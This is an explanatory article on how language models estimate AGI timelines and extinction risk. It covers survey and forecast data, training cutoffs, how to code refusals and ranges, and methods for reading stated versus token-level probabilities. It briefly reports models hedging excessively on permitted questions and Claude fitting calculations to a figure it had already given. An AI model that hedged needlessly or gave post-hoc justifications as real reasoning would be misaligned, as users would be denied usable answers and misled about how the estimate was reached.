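| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people in every occupation | 2116 |
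| Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power | AGI, with varying definitions | 2030s |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | AI passes a set of capability tests, in some versions including robotics | about 2030 |
| Some forecasters, including leaders of major AI companies | AGI | 2027–2030 |

The later dates come mostly from researchers answering broad questions, and the earlier ones from people who follow AI timelines closely or run AI companies. The dates differ partly because the survey is from 2023 and the other forecasts are from 2025 or 2026, and partly because forecasters define AGI differently. But Sarma and colleagues find substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition and look at the same data.

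None of the dates in the summary comes with a probability that AGI never arrives. The curves fitted to the 2023 survey assign that outcome zero probability. The company leaders' forecasts are also hard to interpret, because "AGI by 2030" could mean a 50% chance or near certainty. If a model repeats one of these dates as its own estimate, the same uncertainty remains.

### Training cutoffs and web access

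A model's training text ends at a date called its training cutoff. Without a search tool or newer information in the prompt, the model has no access to anything published later. This matters more for AGI dates than for most subjects because human forecasts have changed so much. The researchers' median date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. Metaculus forecasts went from about 50 years away to about five. A model trained on the older figures could present them as current expert opinion.

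A recent cutoff may not solve the problem, because the training text still includes the older forecasts, and articles quoting them could outnumber those quoting the new ones. There is some evidence that models rely on published dates. In the 2024 study, seven of the 16 models discussed earlier predictions. Phi-3 Medium, for example, cited the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. In the reasoning text from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned Metaculus, prediction markets and the forecasts of AI company leaders before settling on a number.

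Models can also be wrong about what year it is. Davide and colleagues included the date in their prompt, but the prompts in the 2026 study did not, and one of them referred to "the next decade". A model that assumes the present is the end of its training data would start that decade too early. An answer such as "in about ten years" would also mean a different calendar date depending on the year the model assumes it is.

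Even a reasonable forecast becomes outdated as time passes without AGI. On the constant-hazard curve, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 was 12.25% in July 2024. If AGI still had not arrived by October 2026, the chance would fall to about 8%, because only a little over four years would remain, and the median would move from 2059 to 2061. A model that repeated a memorised "12% by 2030" would then give too high a probability under the curve's own assumptions. News of faster progress could easily outweigh this effect, but the forecast of a model without recent information would not reflect that news.

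Web access can give a model the current date, recent forecasts and news about AI. It also makes the answer depend on which pages the search returns, and a page with a prominent forecast could largely determine the result. Kauk did not allow web access in his extinction survey and excluded five models that answer through live web search. His method suits measuring what models have absorbed in training, but someone who wants an up-to-date AGI forecast has good reason to allow searches.

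The 2024 study gives only weak evidence about the size of the effect. The highest estimate came from pplx-70b-online, which Perplexity built to search the web, but GPT-4o was less than three points lower, presumably without searching. A proper test would give the same model the same question on the same day, with and without web access, and with and without the current date in the prompt. Repeating the test on models with different training cutoffs would show whether their dates follow the human forecasts made around the time their training data ended.

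## Refusals, hedged answers and missing numbers

The results so far are mostly averages of numbers that models gave. But a model asked for p(doom) may decline to answer, list what experts think, or give a range as wide as "1% to 50%". Researchers have to decide which replies count as estimates, and their decision can change the average considerably.

### Sorting the replies

Most replies fit one of five types. The examples here are invented.

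| Type of reply | Example | Coding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "Nobody can put a meaningful number on this." | Record no number, but count the reply |
| Report of other people's estimates | "Surveyed researchers gave a median of 5%, and some experts go much higher." | Record the figures as other people's |
| Range | "Somewhere between 1% and 50%." | Record both ends |
| Conditional number | "About 30% if AI companies keep racing each other." | Record the number with its condition |
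| Single estimate | "Roughly 10%, but I'm very unsure." | Record the number and note the caveat |

Many replies mix these types. A workable rule is to code the most definite answer the model presents as its own. Under this rule, "Experts range from 1% to 50%, and I lean towards 10%" counts as an estimate of 10%. Some replies remain unclear, such as "10% seems reasonable given the surveys", so two people should code a sample independently and compare results. If a model replies "never" when asked for the date of AGI, that counts as an answer rather than a refusal.

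A conditional number needs particular care because it can be far from the model's overall estimate. Suppose a model gives a 30% risk if companies keep racing and 4% if they don't, and gives each case a 50% probability. Its overall estimate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4%, or 17%. A researcher who recorded the 30% as p(doom) would overstate the model's estimate by 13 percentage points.

Studies also differ in what they count as an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as refusing to answer definitively, which could include giving a very wide range. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) separates abstention from hedging because abstention can withhold useful information, while a hedged answer is often hard to use in later work. Refusal rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

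A conversation that a forum user posted in March 2024 shows how the types combine. The user asked Claude Sonnet for its best guess at the chance that a future superintelligence would harm humanity if people made no radical changes to their priorities. Claude answered 30–50%, citing the views of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, and repeated the condition. Under the rules above, this is a conditional range attributed partly to other people's views. When the user tried the same exchange in a new session, Claude would not give a number. The original answer came from a longer conversation, so the difference may be due to earlier messages or to chance. This is one anecdote about an old model, so it can't be used to estimate how often models refuse.

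### Why models refuse or hedge

The first few tokens are sampled randomly and can determine which kind of reply a user gets. A reply that begins "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins "I'd estimate" will probably reach a number. If the people or programs that rate answers during post-training score cautious answers higher on uncertain subjects, the model will hedge more often, even when it has enough information for an estimate.

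A vague question can also be a good reason not to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al.) includes underspecified and ill-posed questions among those where a model should sometimes abstain. "What is your p(doom)?" specifies neither an event nor a deadline, so it is sensible for a model to ask what the user means by doom. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions, so a confident number from such a model does not show that the question had a usable answer.

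Hedging is also a poor measure of how uncertain a model is. On factual questions, models often answer decisively even when repeated runs give different answers. Prompts that encourage them to express doubt can make them hedge more, but not reliably on the questions where their answers vary most.

A model can develop a habit of hedging that its own developer considers excessive. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes the system card Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. Under the heading "Excessive uncertainty about experiences", Anthropic notes that the model often hedges when asked about its own experiences, which is a different subject from AI risk.

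### What the developers' rules say about opinions

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. It also gives each rule a level of authority. Users can override a "user-level" default only by explicitly asking for something else, but the context of their request can be enough to override a "guideline".

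*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels of rules in an earlier version of the spec, from February 2025. "Assume an objective point of view" was a user-level default, while "Express uncertainty" was a guideline. A user who asked for one number without caveats would therefore override the guideline on uncertainty, but would probably have to ask explicitly for the model's own view to override the default on objectivity. Another guideline was that no topic is off limits, apart from separate restrictions. In its announcement, OpenAI described this as support for intellectual freedom, even on controversial subjects. These rules give a model little reason to refuse a question about extinction, but the rule on objectivity could easily lead it to list expert views instead of giving an estimate.

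Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes two aims that can conflict here. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, which includes expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and says they violate its honesty norms. But it also wants Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could influence society as a whole. Claude should generally not offer unsolicited opinions on political and social topics. It should by default give balanced perspectives on controversial topics, but operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this default off.

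The constitution's warning about unsolicited opinions doesn't apply when a user asks for p(doom). The constitution could still support answering with either a number or an overview of expert estimates. Anthropic also lets operators instruct Claude not to answer certain questions, so a refusal from a company's chatbot may reflect that company's instructions rather than Claude's training.

Anthropic applies its honesty norms only to sincere statements, not to what Claude says in role-play that both sides understand as such. Davide and colleagues told their models to act as superforecasters when they asked about AGI. By Anthropic's standard, a number given in that role need not be one the model would state sincerely.

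### How closely models follow the rules

Both companies warn that their models do not always behave as described. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow their described behavior, using 596 short test conversations on 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking.

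These rates cover all of the Model Spec's requirements for text conversations, from following instructions to style, so they are weak evidence about hedging. There were fewer than three test conversations per requirement on average, so even a separate result for the rule on uncertainty would be imprecise. The grader was also one of OpenAI's own models. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the tests do not reflect how often each situation comes up in real use.

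Models sometimes take sides on questions without a correct answer. Anthropic compared twelve models from four companies on questions that forced a choice between two values. One was whether an internet provider should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 strongly supported lower prices for the poorer communities, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. A rule in favour of balance therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced answer, and this may also be true for questions about p(doom).

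### How often a number is missing

Refusals were rare or absent in the two main studies that asked models about AGI or extinction, but both used prompts that demanded a number. Davide and colleagues report a probability for all 16 of their models. In Kauk's extinction survey, 3,220 of 3,330 calls produced a valid answer, and the other 110 failed for different reasons:

- 70 were technical failures
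- 36 had no usable JSON, the format that the prompt required
- 4 had JSON with missing or invalid values.

Kauk does not report how many of the last 40 were refusals. If all 40 were, the refusal rate would be 1.2% of calls. It could also be zero, because a model can break the format by accident. He has published the raw replies, so anyone could classify those 40.

The failures were concentrated in a few models. By subtraction, 55 of the 110 came from the eight models that Kauk left out of his analysis, six of which never gave a valid answer. Leaving out those six is probably harmless if they failed for technical reasons, but if they refused to answer, the analysis excludes the models most prone to refusing.

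Neither study measured how often models refuse when someone asks about p(doom) in an ordinary chat. Kauk used no system prompt, which under Anthropic's constitution suggests that a developer is probably testing the model, rather than an inexperienced user asking for advice. A chat app has a system prompt and no required format, so refusals could be much more common there. The rate may also change when a developer updates its rules. For example, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A refusal rate is therefore most useful when reported with the date, the product and the full prompt.

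### What a required format does

Kauk's prompt offered no option to decline, though models could express doubt through wide bounds or in their explanations. In 419 of the valid replies (13%), the model added text around the JSON despite an instruction not to. Some of that text may have contained caveats, but it doesn't affect the recorded probability.

Researchers who favour a required format can argue that it elicits an estimate the model would otherwise not give. A person who says "I have no idea" may still be sure that the risk is below 90%, and a follow-up question would show this. Similarly, a model trained to be cautious may have learned enough about AI risk to distinguish a 10% chance from a 60% chance, even if it normally declines to give a figure.

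The opposing argument is that the format creates the estimate. Once a reply reaches the probability field, a number is by far the most likely continuation, whether or not the model would have offered one freely. A model that would normally report other people's estimates has to choose one or invent a compromise. The high rate of valid answers doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

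Other transcripts from the 2024 forum discussion give some support to each side. Another user got a range of 30–40% from Claude Opus and asked for a calculation. Claude multiplied 80%, 60% and 70% to get 33.6%. When the user questioned these inputs, Claude changed two of them, to 95% and 60%, and got 34.2%. In a separate conversation, Claude Opus calculated a range of 15–27% and then "expanded" it to 30–40%, which doesn't overlap with the calculated range. The calculations look like attempts to justify a figure Claude had already given. But 30–40% also came up in separate runs, so the request for precision may have produced the decimals but not the rough size of the estimate.

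Three tests would provide better evidence:

- Add an option to decline to the format and count how many models use it. If many do, the original format was forcing answers.
- Ask the same model many times without a format, and compare the numbers it volunteers with those it gives in the required field. A large difference would mean that the format changes the estimate.
- Use the same format for a question that nobody could answer, such as the chance that an unnamed person's unnamed plan will succeed. If models fill in a precise number and narrow bounds there too, a precise answer about extinction is less impressive.

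### Averages when some replies are missing

Researchers who leave out refusals assume that the missing answers would have had the same average as the others, which may be wrong. A model might refuse mainly when it would otherwise give an alarming number, or mainly when the event seems too remote to quantify.

Researchers can instead calculate the lowest and highest averages that are possible. Suppose 60 of 100 replies give probabilities that average 12%, and 40 refuse. If every refusal stood for 0%, the overall average would be 0.6 × 12%, or 7.2%. If every refusal stood for 100%, it would be 7.2% + 40%, or 47.2%. In general, if a share r of the replies is missing and the others have an average of m, the overall average lies between

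(1 − r)m and (1 − r)m + r

The distance between the two bounds is always r, so running the prompt more often doesn't reduce it unless the refusal rate falls. An extra assumption can reduce it, but researchers should state that assumption. For instance, assuming that the missing estimates would all have been 30% or lower would reduce the upper bound in the example from 47.2% to 19.2%.

The median is often less sensitive. In the same example, the median would lie between the tenth and eleventh lowest of the 60 numbers if all refusals stood for 0%, and between the fiftieth and fifty-first if they all stood for 100%. If most of the 60 numbers are close to 12%, both medians are too. But if more than half of the replies are refusals, the median could be anything from 0% to 100%.

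Missing answers made little difference to Kauk's result. The reported mean was 10.2%. Including the six models that never gave a valid answer would have changed it to 10.0% if they had all answered 0%, or 12.4% if they had all answered 100%. The median would hardly have moved. The effect of the format on the models that did answer is a much larger source of doubt.

These bounds also assume that a model has an estimate every time it refuses to give one. If it has none, there is no average across all replies to recover. Either way, it is accurate to report that 60% of replies gave a number and that those numbers averaged 12%.

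### Turning a range into one number

Ranges need a different treatment, because a reply of "1% to 50%" contains information but no central estimate. If a and b are the two ends as probabilities between 0 and 1, three common ways to calculate one are:

- the midpoint, (a + b) / 2
- the geometric mean, √(ab)
- the average of the log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), converted back into a probability.

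| Range | Midpoint | Geometric mean | Average log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% to 50% | 40.0% | 38.7% | 39.6% |
| 5% to 20% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 10.3% |
| 1% to 50% | 25.5% | 7.1% | 9.1% |

When a range is narrow, it hardly matters whether a researcher reports its midpoint or its geometric mean. But if a model replies "1% to 50%", the researcher could report a p(doom) of 25.5% using the midpoint or about 7% using the geometric mean.

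When the lower end of a range is small, the midpoint depends almost entirely on the upper end. The midpoint of 0.01% to 50% is about 25%, nearly the same as that of 1% to 50%, although the lower end is a hundred times smaller. The geometric mean reflects that difference, but its result depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or about avoiding it. For a 1% to 50% risk of catastrophe, the geometric mean is 7.1%. The same range expressed as a chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50% to 99%, which has a geometric mean of 70.4% and so implies a risk of 29.6%. Averaging the log-odds gives a risk of 9.1% either way, but this fails if one end of the range is 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite.

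No formula can determine what the ends of a range represent. They might be the limits of a 90% interval, the lowest and highest expert estimates, or the results of an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. It is safest to record both ends and then ask the model for a single estimate, though the model may produce that number only because it was asked. In Kauk's published data, the models gave a best estimate as well as both ends of an interval, so researchers could check which formula comes closest to the best estimates before applying it to replies that contain only a range.

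## Stated probabilities, token probabilities and repeated samples

A model may reply "about 10%", but its token probabilities and repeated runs can give other figures for the same event. These figures can differ widely without any error, because they measure different things.

### Formulas for the main readouts

In the table, N is the number of runs, s_j is the number the model states in run j, and p_i is the probability that the model writes the number n_i.

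| Readout | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | s | The number in a single reply |
| Yes-or-no token probability | P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) | How strongly the model favours "Yes" over "No" as its next token |
| Expected value over numbers | Σ p_i n_i / Σ p_i | The average of the numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities |
| Share of "yes" | "yes" replies / N | How often the model answers "yes" |
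| Mean of repeated answers | m = Σ s_j / N | The average stated number |
| Spread of repeated answers | √(Σ (s_j − m)² / (N − 1)) | The standard deviation of the stated numbers |

The yes-or-no figures need a question such as "Will AI cause human extinction?", while the other figures need a prompt that asks for a probability. Providers usually report token probabilities as natural logarithms, so a 10% chance appears as −2.30.

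The formulas reduce to how likely the model is to answer "yes" and which number it tends to write. Researchers can measure either quantity through token probabilities or repeated runs. If the model answers immediately and the software samples at temperature 1, the two methods should agree apart from random variation. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites evidence that token probabilities can closely approximate how often each answer would come up in repeated queries.

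Repeated runs give a less precise estimate of the chance of a "yes" than token probabilities do. If that chance is q, the share of "yes" replies in N runs has a standard error of √(q(1 − q) / N). For a q of 5% and 100 runs, this is about 2.2 percentage points. Even if all 100 replies are "no", the chance of a "yes" could still be about 3%.

### Why "no" every time is compatible with a 10% risk

If a model assigned a 10% probability to AI catastrophe and always gave the more likely answer, it would answer "no" every time. It would do the same at 1% or 49%, but at 51% it would answer "yes" every time. For such a model, the share of "yes" answers shows only whether its probability is above or below 50%.

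A different model might give the event a 10% probability and say "yes" in 10% of runs, so that its share of "yes" answers equals its probability. Someone who sees only the replies doesn't know which rule the model follows. If it never says "yes", it might give the event a probability of 0% or 40%.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes this argument with a coin that lands heads more than half the time. A model that has to predict the toss should always say "heads", because this gives the most correct answers. A model that continues a text about a coin toss should say "heads" as often as people write it, which may differ from how often coins land that way. A user who wants the actual chance of heads has to ask the model for it.

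Both problems affect questions about extinction. Before post-training, token probabilities reflect what people write, and people tend to write about what they find remarkable. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of yellow ones. People who worry about AI probably also write more about extinction than people who never think about it. Post-training then rewards individual answers, which pushes the model towards giving its best guess. Developers usually also penalise large departures from the original model, so the final token probabilities may reflect both people's writing habits and the model's best guess.

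Wagner and Abend conclude that stated probabilities are the theoretically sound choice, because an accurate answer to a request for a probability is the probability itself. They acknowledge that models often state poorly calibrated numbers. A simple correction may make token probabilities usable, and this has worked on exam-style questions, but the correction must be fitted to known outcomes, and there are none for AI catastrophe. The case for asking directly is therefore stronger for p(doom) than for most questions, although this doesn't show that the stated number is accurate.

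### What the spread of numbers describes

Take again the invented model that writes 5%, 10% and 20% with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The expected value is

0.3 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.5%

and the standard deviation is about 4.2 percentage points. This spread describes the model's choice of number. It is not the chance of the event, and it is not a margin of error around the true risk either. Changing the temperature shows why:

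| Temperature | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 10.3% | 5.3 points |

The spread at the highest temperature is twice that at the lowest, though the model has learned nothing new about AI in between.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, distinguish the chance of an event from the uncertainty about that chance. They represent a forecast as a beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, but their standard deviations are about 7 and 20 points. Both forecasts get the same score whether or not the event happens, so a single outcome can't show which spread was right. Dai and colleagues instead train the spread on disagreement among human forecasters. A similar method could work for p(doom), but the spread would describe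 how much people disagree.

Answers can also vary because the model interprets the question differently from run to run. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some replies named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The model had the facts, but the question was ambiguous. A model that answers 5% on one run and 20% on the next may likewise have assumed a deadline of 2050 the first time and no deadline the second. Researchers can check this by asking the model to state the event and deadline it assumed along with its probability.

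### Answers that take several tokens

Interfaces return a probability for each token, but many answers consist of several. The probability of an answer made of the tokens w₁ to w_m is the product

P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_m | w₁, …, w_(m−1))

where each factor takes into account the tokens already written. Kauk asked for a number between 0 and 1 in his extinction survey, so a model could have written 10% as "0.1", "0.10" or "0.100". Its full probability of answering 10% is the sum over all of these.

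The probability that a model writes an answer is the product of the answer's token probabilities. Some studies use the geometric mean instead, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 90%, the product is 54% and the geometric mean is 73%.

Expected values are harder to calculate. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, use this formula for two-digit percentages:

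expected value = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. The probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit, but an interface normally returns them only for the tens digit that the model wrote. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore treat the two digits as independent. They consider this reasonable because the tens digit contributes most of the total.

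This method works better for a typical confidence of 95% than for a small risk. If the invented model writes its 5% as "05", the tens digits contribute 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 8 points. The formula then gives 8% on a run where the model writes "10" or "20", because the units digit is 0, and 13% on a run where it writes "05", because the units digit is 5. The correct value is 9.5%. The errors cancel out over many runs, but the method was meant to avoid the need for many runs. The error is worse if a model writes "5" without a leading zero, because the formula would count the 5 as 50.

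A different weakness of the yes-or-no readout is that replies can start with other words. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) notes that the probabilities of the permitted options can therefore add up to less than one. If a model gives "Yes" 2% and "No" 38%, and the other 60% goes to openings such as "Nobody" and "There", the formula gives 2 / (2 + 38), or 5%, but leaves out most of the likely replies. The true share of "yes" answers would be 62% if all the other openings led to a "yes" in different words, and 2% if none did. Researchers could instead sort complete replies by meaning, but Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear how to count an answer such as "probably heads". An answer of "probably not" would cause the same difficulty.

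### A preference for round numbers

Models give some numbers much more often than others. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence as a percentage. It used only eight values on the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were 95%. The researchers found similar clustering on three other classification datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

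Some models round their stated probabilities more often than others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the sex and current age of an unnamed person and asked them to guess the age at death. Each model also stated the probability that its guess was within a given number of years of the truth. This probability was a round number in every answer from GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3, but in only 29% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 18% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, models marketed as reasoning models gave round numbers 61% of the time and the others 91%, although Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, did so almost 99% of the time.

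Rounding can hide differences between models. If one model's expected value is 8% and another's is 12%, both may write "10%" on nearly every run. Rounding could explain some of the agreement in Kauk's survey. The model replies he published would show how often models wrote exactly 0.1, but not what they might have written without rounding.

Token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail. On the four datasets of Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated at most 12 different values per dataset, while the digit formula produced at least 630. The calculated values also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. Accuracy after discarding low-confidence answers, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from 0.713 to 0.736. But the average calibration error was almost the same, at 0.235 for the stated values and 0.234 for the calculated ones. An estimate of 9.37% from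 this method would therefore be more precise than a stated 10%, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

### When providers hide token probabilities

Users of commercial models often can't see the token probabilities. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not provide them and that companies usually withhold them for reasoning models. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reports that in mid-2025 Google's Gemini did not provide them and ChatGPT returned them for at most the five most likely tokens. But Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI among the providers that return none. The two accounts of OpenAI may refer to different models or dates, so researchers need to check access for the specific model they plan to use.

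A list of five tokens can be too short to calculate an expected value. Suppose the five visible numbers have a total probability of 90% and a weighted average of 9%. The missing 10% could belong to numbers anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the expected value could be anywhere from 8.1% to 18.1%. Most of the missing probability probably belongs to numbers near the visible ones, but a few very high answers would raise the expected value noticeably.

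This problem doesn't arise with models whose weights can be downloaded, because researchers can run them on their own computers and record every probability. They can run other models repeatedly instead, but this costs more. Asking for several weighted estimates in one reply is cheaper, but it changes the prompt.

### Averaging over reasoning texts

Token probabilities are hardest to interpret when a model writes reasoning before its answer. If the reasoning ends with "so I would say 10%", the model will then write "10" with a probability close to 100%. That probability only shows that the model is copying its own conclusion, not that the estimate is certain. Another run could have reached 20% and then written "20" with a probability just as high.

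Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, treat a stated confidence as depending on the question, the reasoning and the answer before it. For a probability estimate, the chance that a model gives the number n in reply to the prompt x is therefore an average over all the reasoning texts r that it might write:

P(n | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(n | x, r)

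Nobody can list every possible text, so researchers have to sample some, read the token probabilities after each one and average them.

As an invented example, a model multiplies guessed probabilities in half of its reasoning texts and arrives at 5%. In the other half it compares AI with earlier technologies and arrives at 20%. After any one text, the next number is practically certain and the spread is zero. Over all texts, the mean is 12.5% and the standard deviation is 7.5 points. In general,

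total variance = average variance within texts + variance between the texts' means

and a single reading leaves out the second part, which in this example is all of it. With 25 reasoning texts, the standard error of the mean would be 7.5 / √25, or 1.5 points.

No published study seems to have tested this kind of averaging on forecasts. For many reasoning models, reading the token probabilities may be unnecessary. If the text a model writes before its answer almost completely determines the number, averaging the stated numbers from the same runs gives nearly the same result. Kauk averaged the stated numbers from five runs.

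### Comparisons on questions with known answers

Most studies that compare readouts use exam or quiz questions. They usually report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

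Early results conflicted. *JEV versus LLMs* cites OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which show that the expected calibration error (ECE) of its answer probabilities on part of a multiple-choice test rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. It also describes a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, in which models including GPT-4 and Claude 2 often stated confidence that was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples, in some cases with half the error. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues instead found agreement among sampled answers more useful than stated confidence.

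Nan and colleagues also found that sampling worked best. On factual questions people had typed into a search engine, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.455, compared with 0.140 for the agreement among its answers. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.077 and 0.031. Such questions have one right answer, and wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so agreement suggests that the answer is right.

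Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer an explanation for some of the conflicting results. They tested each of five open models on four sets of questions. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and the judgment of whether the answer was right, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. That text was either the question alone or the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

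The average token-based confidence in the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The change of prompt shifted the difference in ECE between stated and token-based confidence by 0.287 on average, about as much as the original difference of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it reversed which readout was better calibrated.

Changing the scale alone can't explain this. Kim and Kang also measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. For token probabilities, this was 57% after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt. Stated confidence, at 70% in both cases, did better than token probabilities after the bare question and worse after the original prompt. The effect came mostly from the instruction in the prompt and also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The tests did not include models that reason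 before answering.

Stated confidence did poorly in another test, in which Kim and Kang inserted an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The model gave the standard correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one. On trivia questions, writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points. If p(doom) estimates behave similarly, rewording the event without changing its meaning could change the number considerably.

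### Habits that survive training

The clustering at high values comes from the model's training. Wang and colleagues took ten answers per question from three reasoning models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at high values for both wrong and right answers.

They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a method that rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. Calibration improved on average, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues moved from an easier set of problems to a harder one, the share of correct answers fell by 39.1% and average confidence by only 9.7%.

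They give a mathematical reason. This kind of training only learns from values the model actually tries. If π_i is the probability that the model states the value c_i, the strength of the training signal for that value is

π_i × (u_i − J)

where u_i is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward over all values. For a value that the model states in 1% of cases, the signal is at most a hundredth of the gap between the highest and lowest expected rewards, even if that value is much more accurate than the usual answer. A model that nearly always says 95% can therefore keep doing so for a long time.

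More targeted training can stop models from giving the same few high confidence values. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) started with two models whose stated confidence clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. They asked the models each training question several times, calculated the share of responses that gave the most common answer, and converted it into a target confidence based on how often answers with similar shares were right. Training on these targets reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04, but did not make the models significantly more accurate.

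This means a developer can greatly change the confidence a model states without making it much better or worse at answering. A new version of a model could therefore give a different p(doom) because its developer trained it to express uncertainty differently, even if its information about AI had stayed the same.

### Comparisons on future events

As Dai and colleagues point out, a perfect system would be 100% confident in its answer to a mathematics problem. But even a perfect forecaster might have to give a future event a probability of 60%, because the outcome involves chance. In a forecast, the probability is the answer itself rather than a measure of confidence in an answer.

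*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) makes one of the few direct comparisons on future events. Yuan and colleagues matched Metaculus questions with news articles to form 1,613 pairs, then asked six small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, for forecasts before and after seeing the news. They checked whether the change in each model's forecast (up, down or none) matched the change in human forecasters' predictions.

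Stated probabilities agreed with the human direction more often than token probabilities did for all six models, but always by less than one percentage point. For the best model, the figures were 35.3% and 34.4%. Yuan and colleagues say there is no clear winner, and two features of their design make the comparison hard to interpret. They ignored changes of less than 5 points in the token probabilities but not in the stated ones. They also measured token probability as the average across all tokens in the answer, which can be high for a confident "no" as well as a confident "yes".

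The form of the question made more difference than the method used to get the forecast from the model. When Yuan and colleagues asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement for one of the 8-billion-parameter models rose from 34% to 49%.

The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) prompted GPT-4o for a probability, then weighted each number the model could have written by its token probability to calculate the expected value and standard deviation. On 72 events, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for ordinary GPT-4o. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

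The improvement is weak evidence for token probabilities, because the system also searched the news, used data on current trends and corrected its forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier results. Any of these could have caused the improvement. Soru and Marshall work for the company that built the system, and it generated the events itself.

Michael and colleagues asked models life-expectancy questions, for which official life tables give the true probabilities. When a guess had to be within one year of the actual age at death, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being right on average, more than three times the real chance of 9.6%. Over all the questions, reasoning models did much better than the others, with an average stated probability of 53.5% and a true average of 54.2%. It would be risky to assume that models overstate p(doom) by the same factor, because on the life-expectancy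 questions they were judging their own guesses and didn't have many published estimates to repeat.

### What applies to an event that nobody can check

No study seems to have compared these readouts for p(doom). The practical faults should still apply, because they don't depend on whether the question has a known answer. Models will split numbers into tokens and give round numbers more often, and their token probabilities will depend on the preceding text.

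Rankings of the methods transfer much less well. Nan and colleagues could show that agreement between runs was a sign of accuracy because they knew the right answers. A model that gives 10% on every run may only have memorised the figure. Researchers could fit a correction for overconfidence to forecasts about elections or product launches and apply it to AI catastrophe, but Steyvers and colleagues found smaller improvements on subjects outside the training data, even for questions of a familiar kind.

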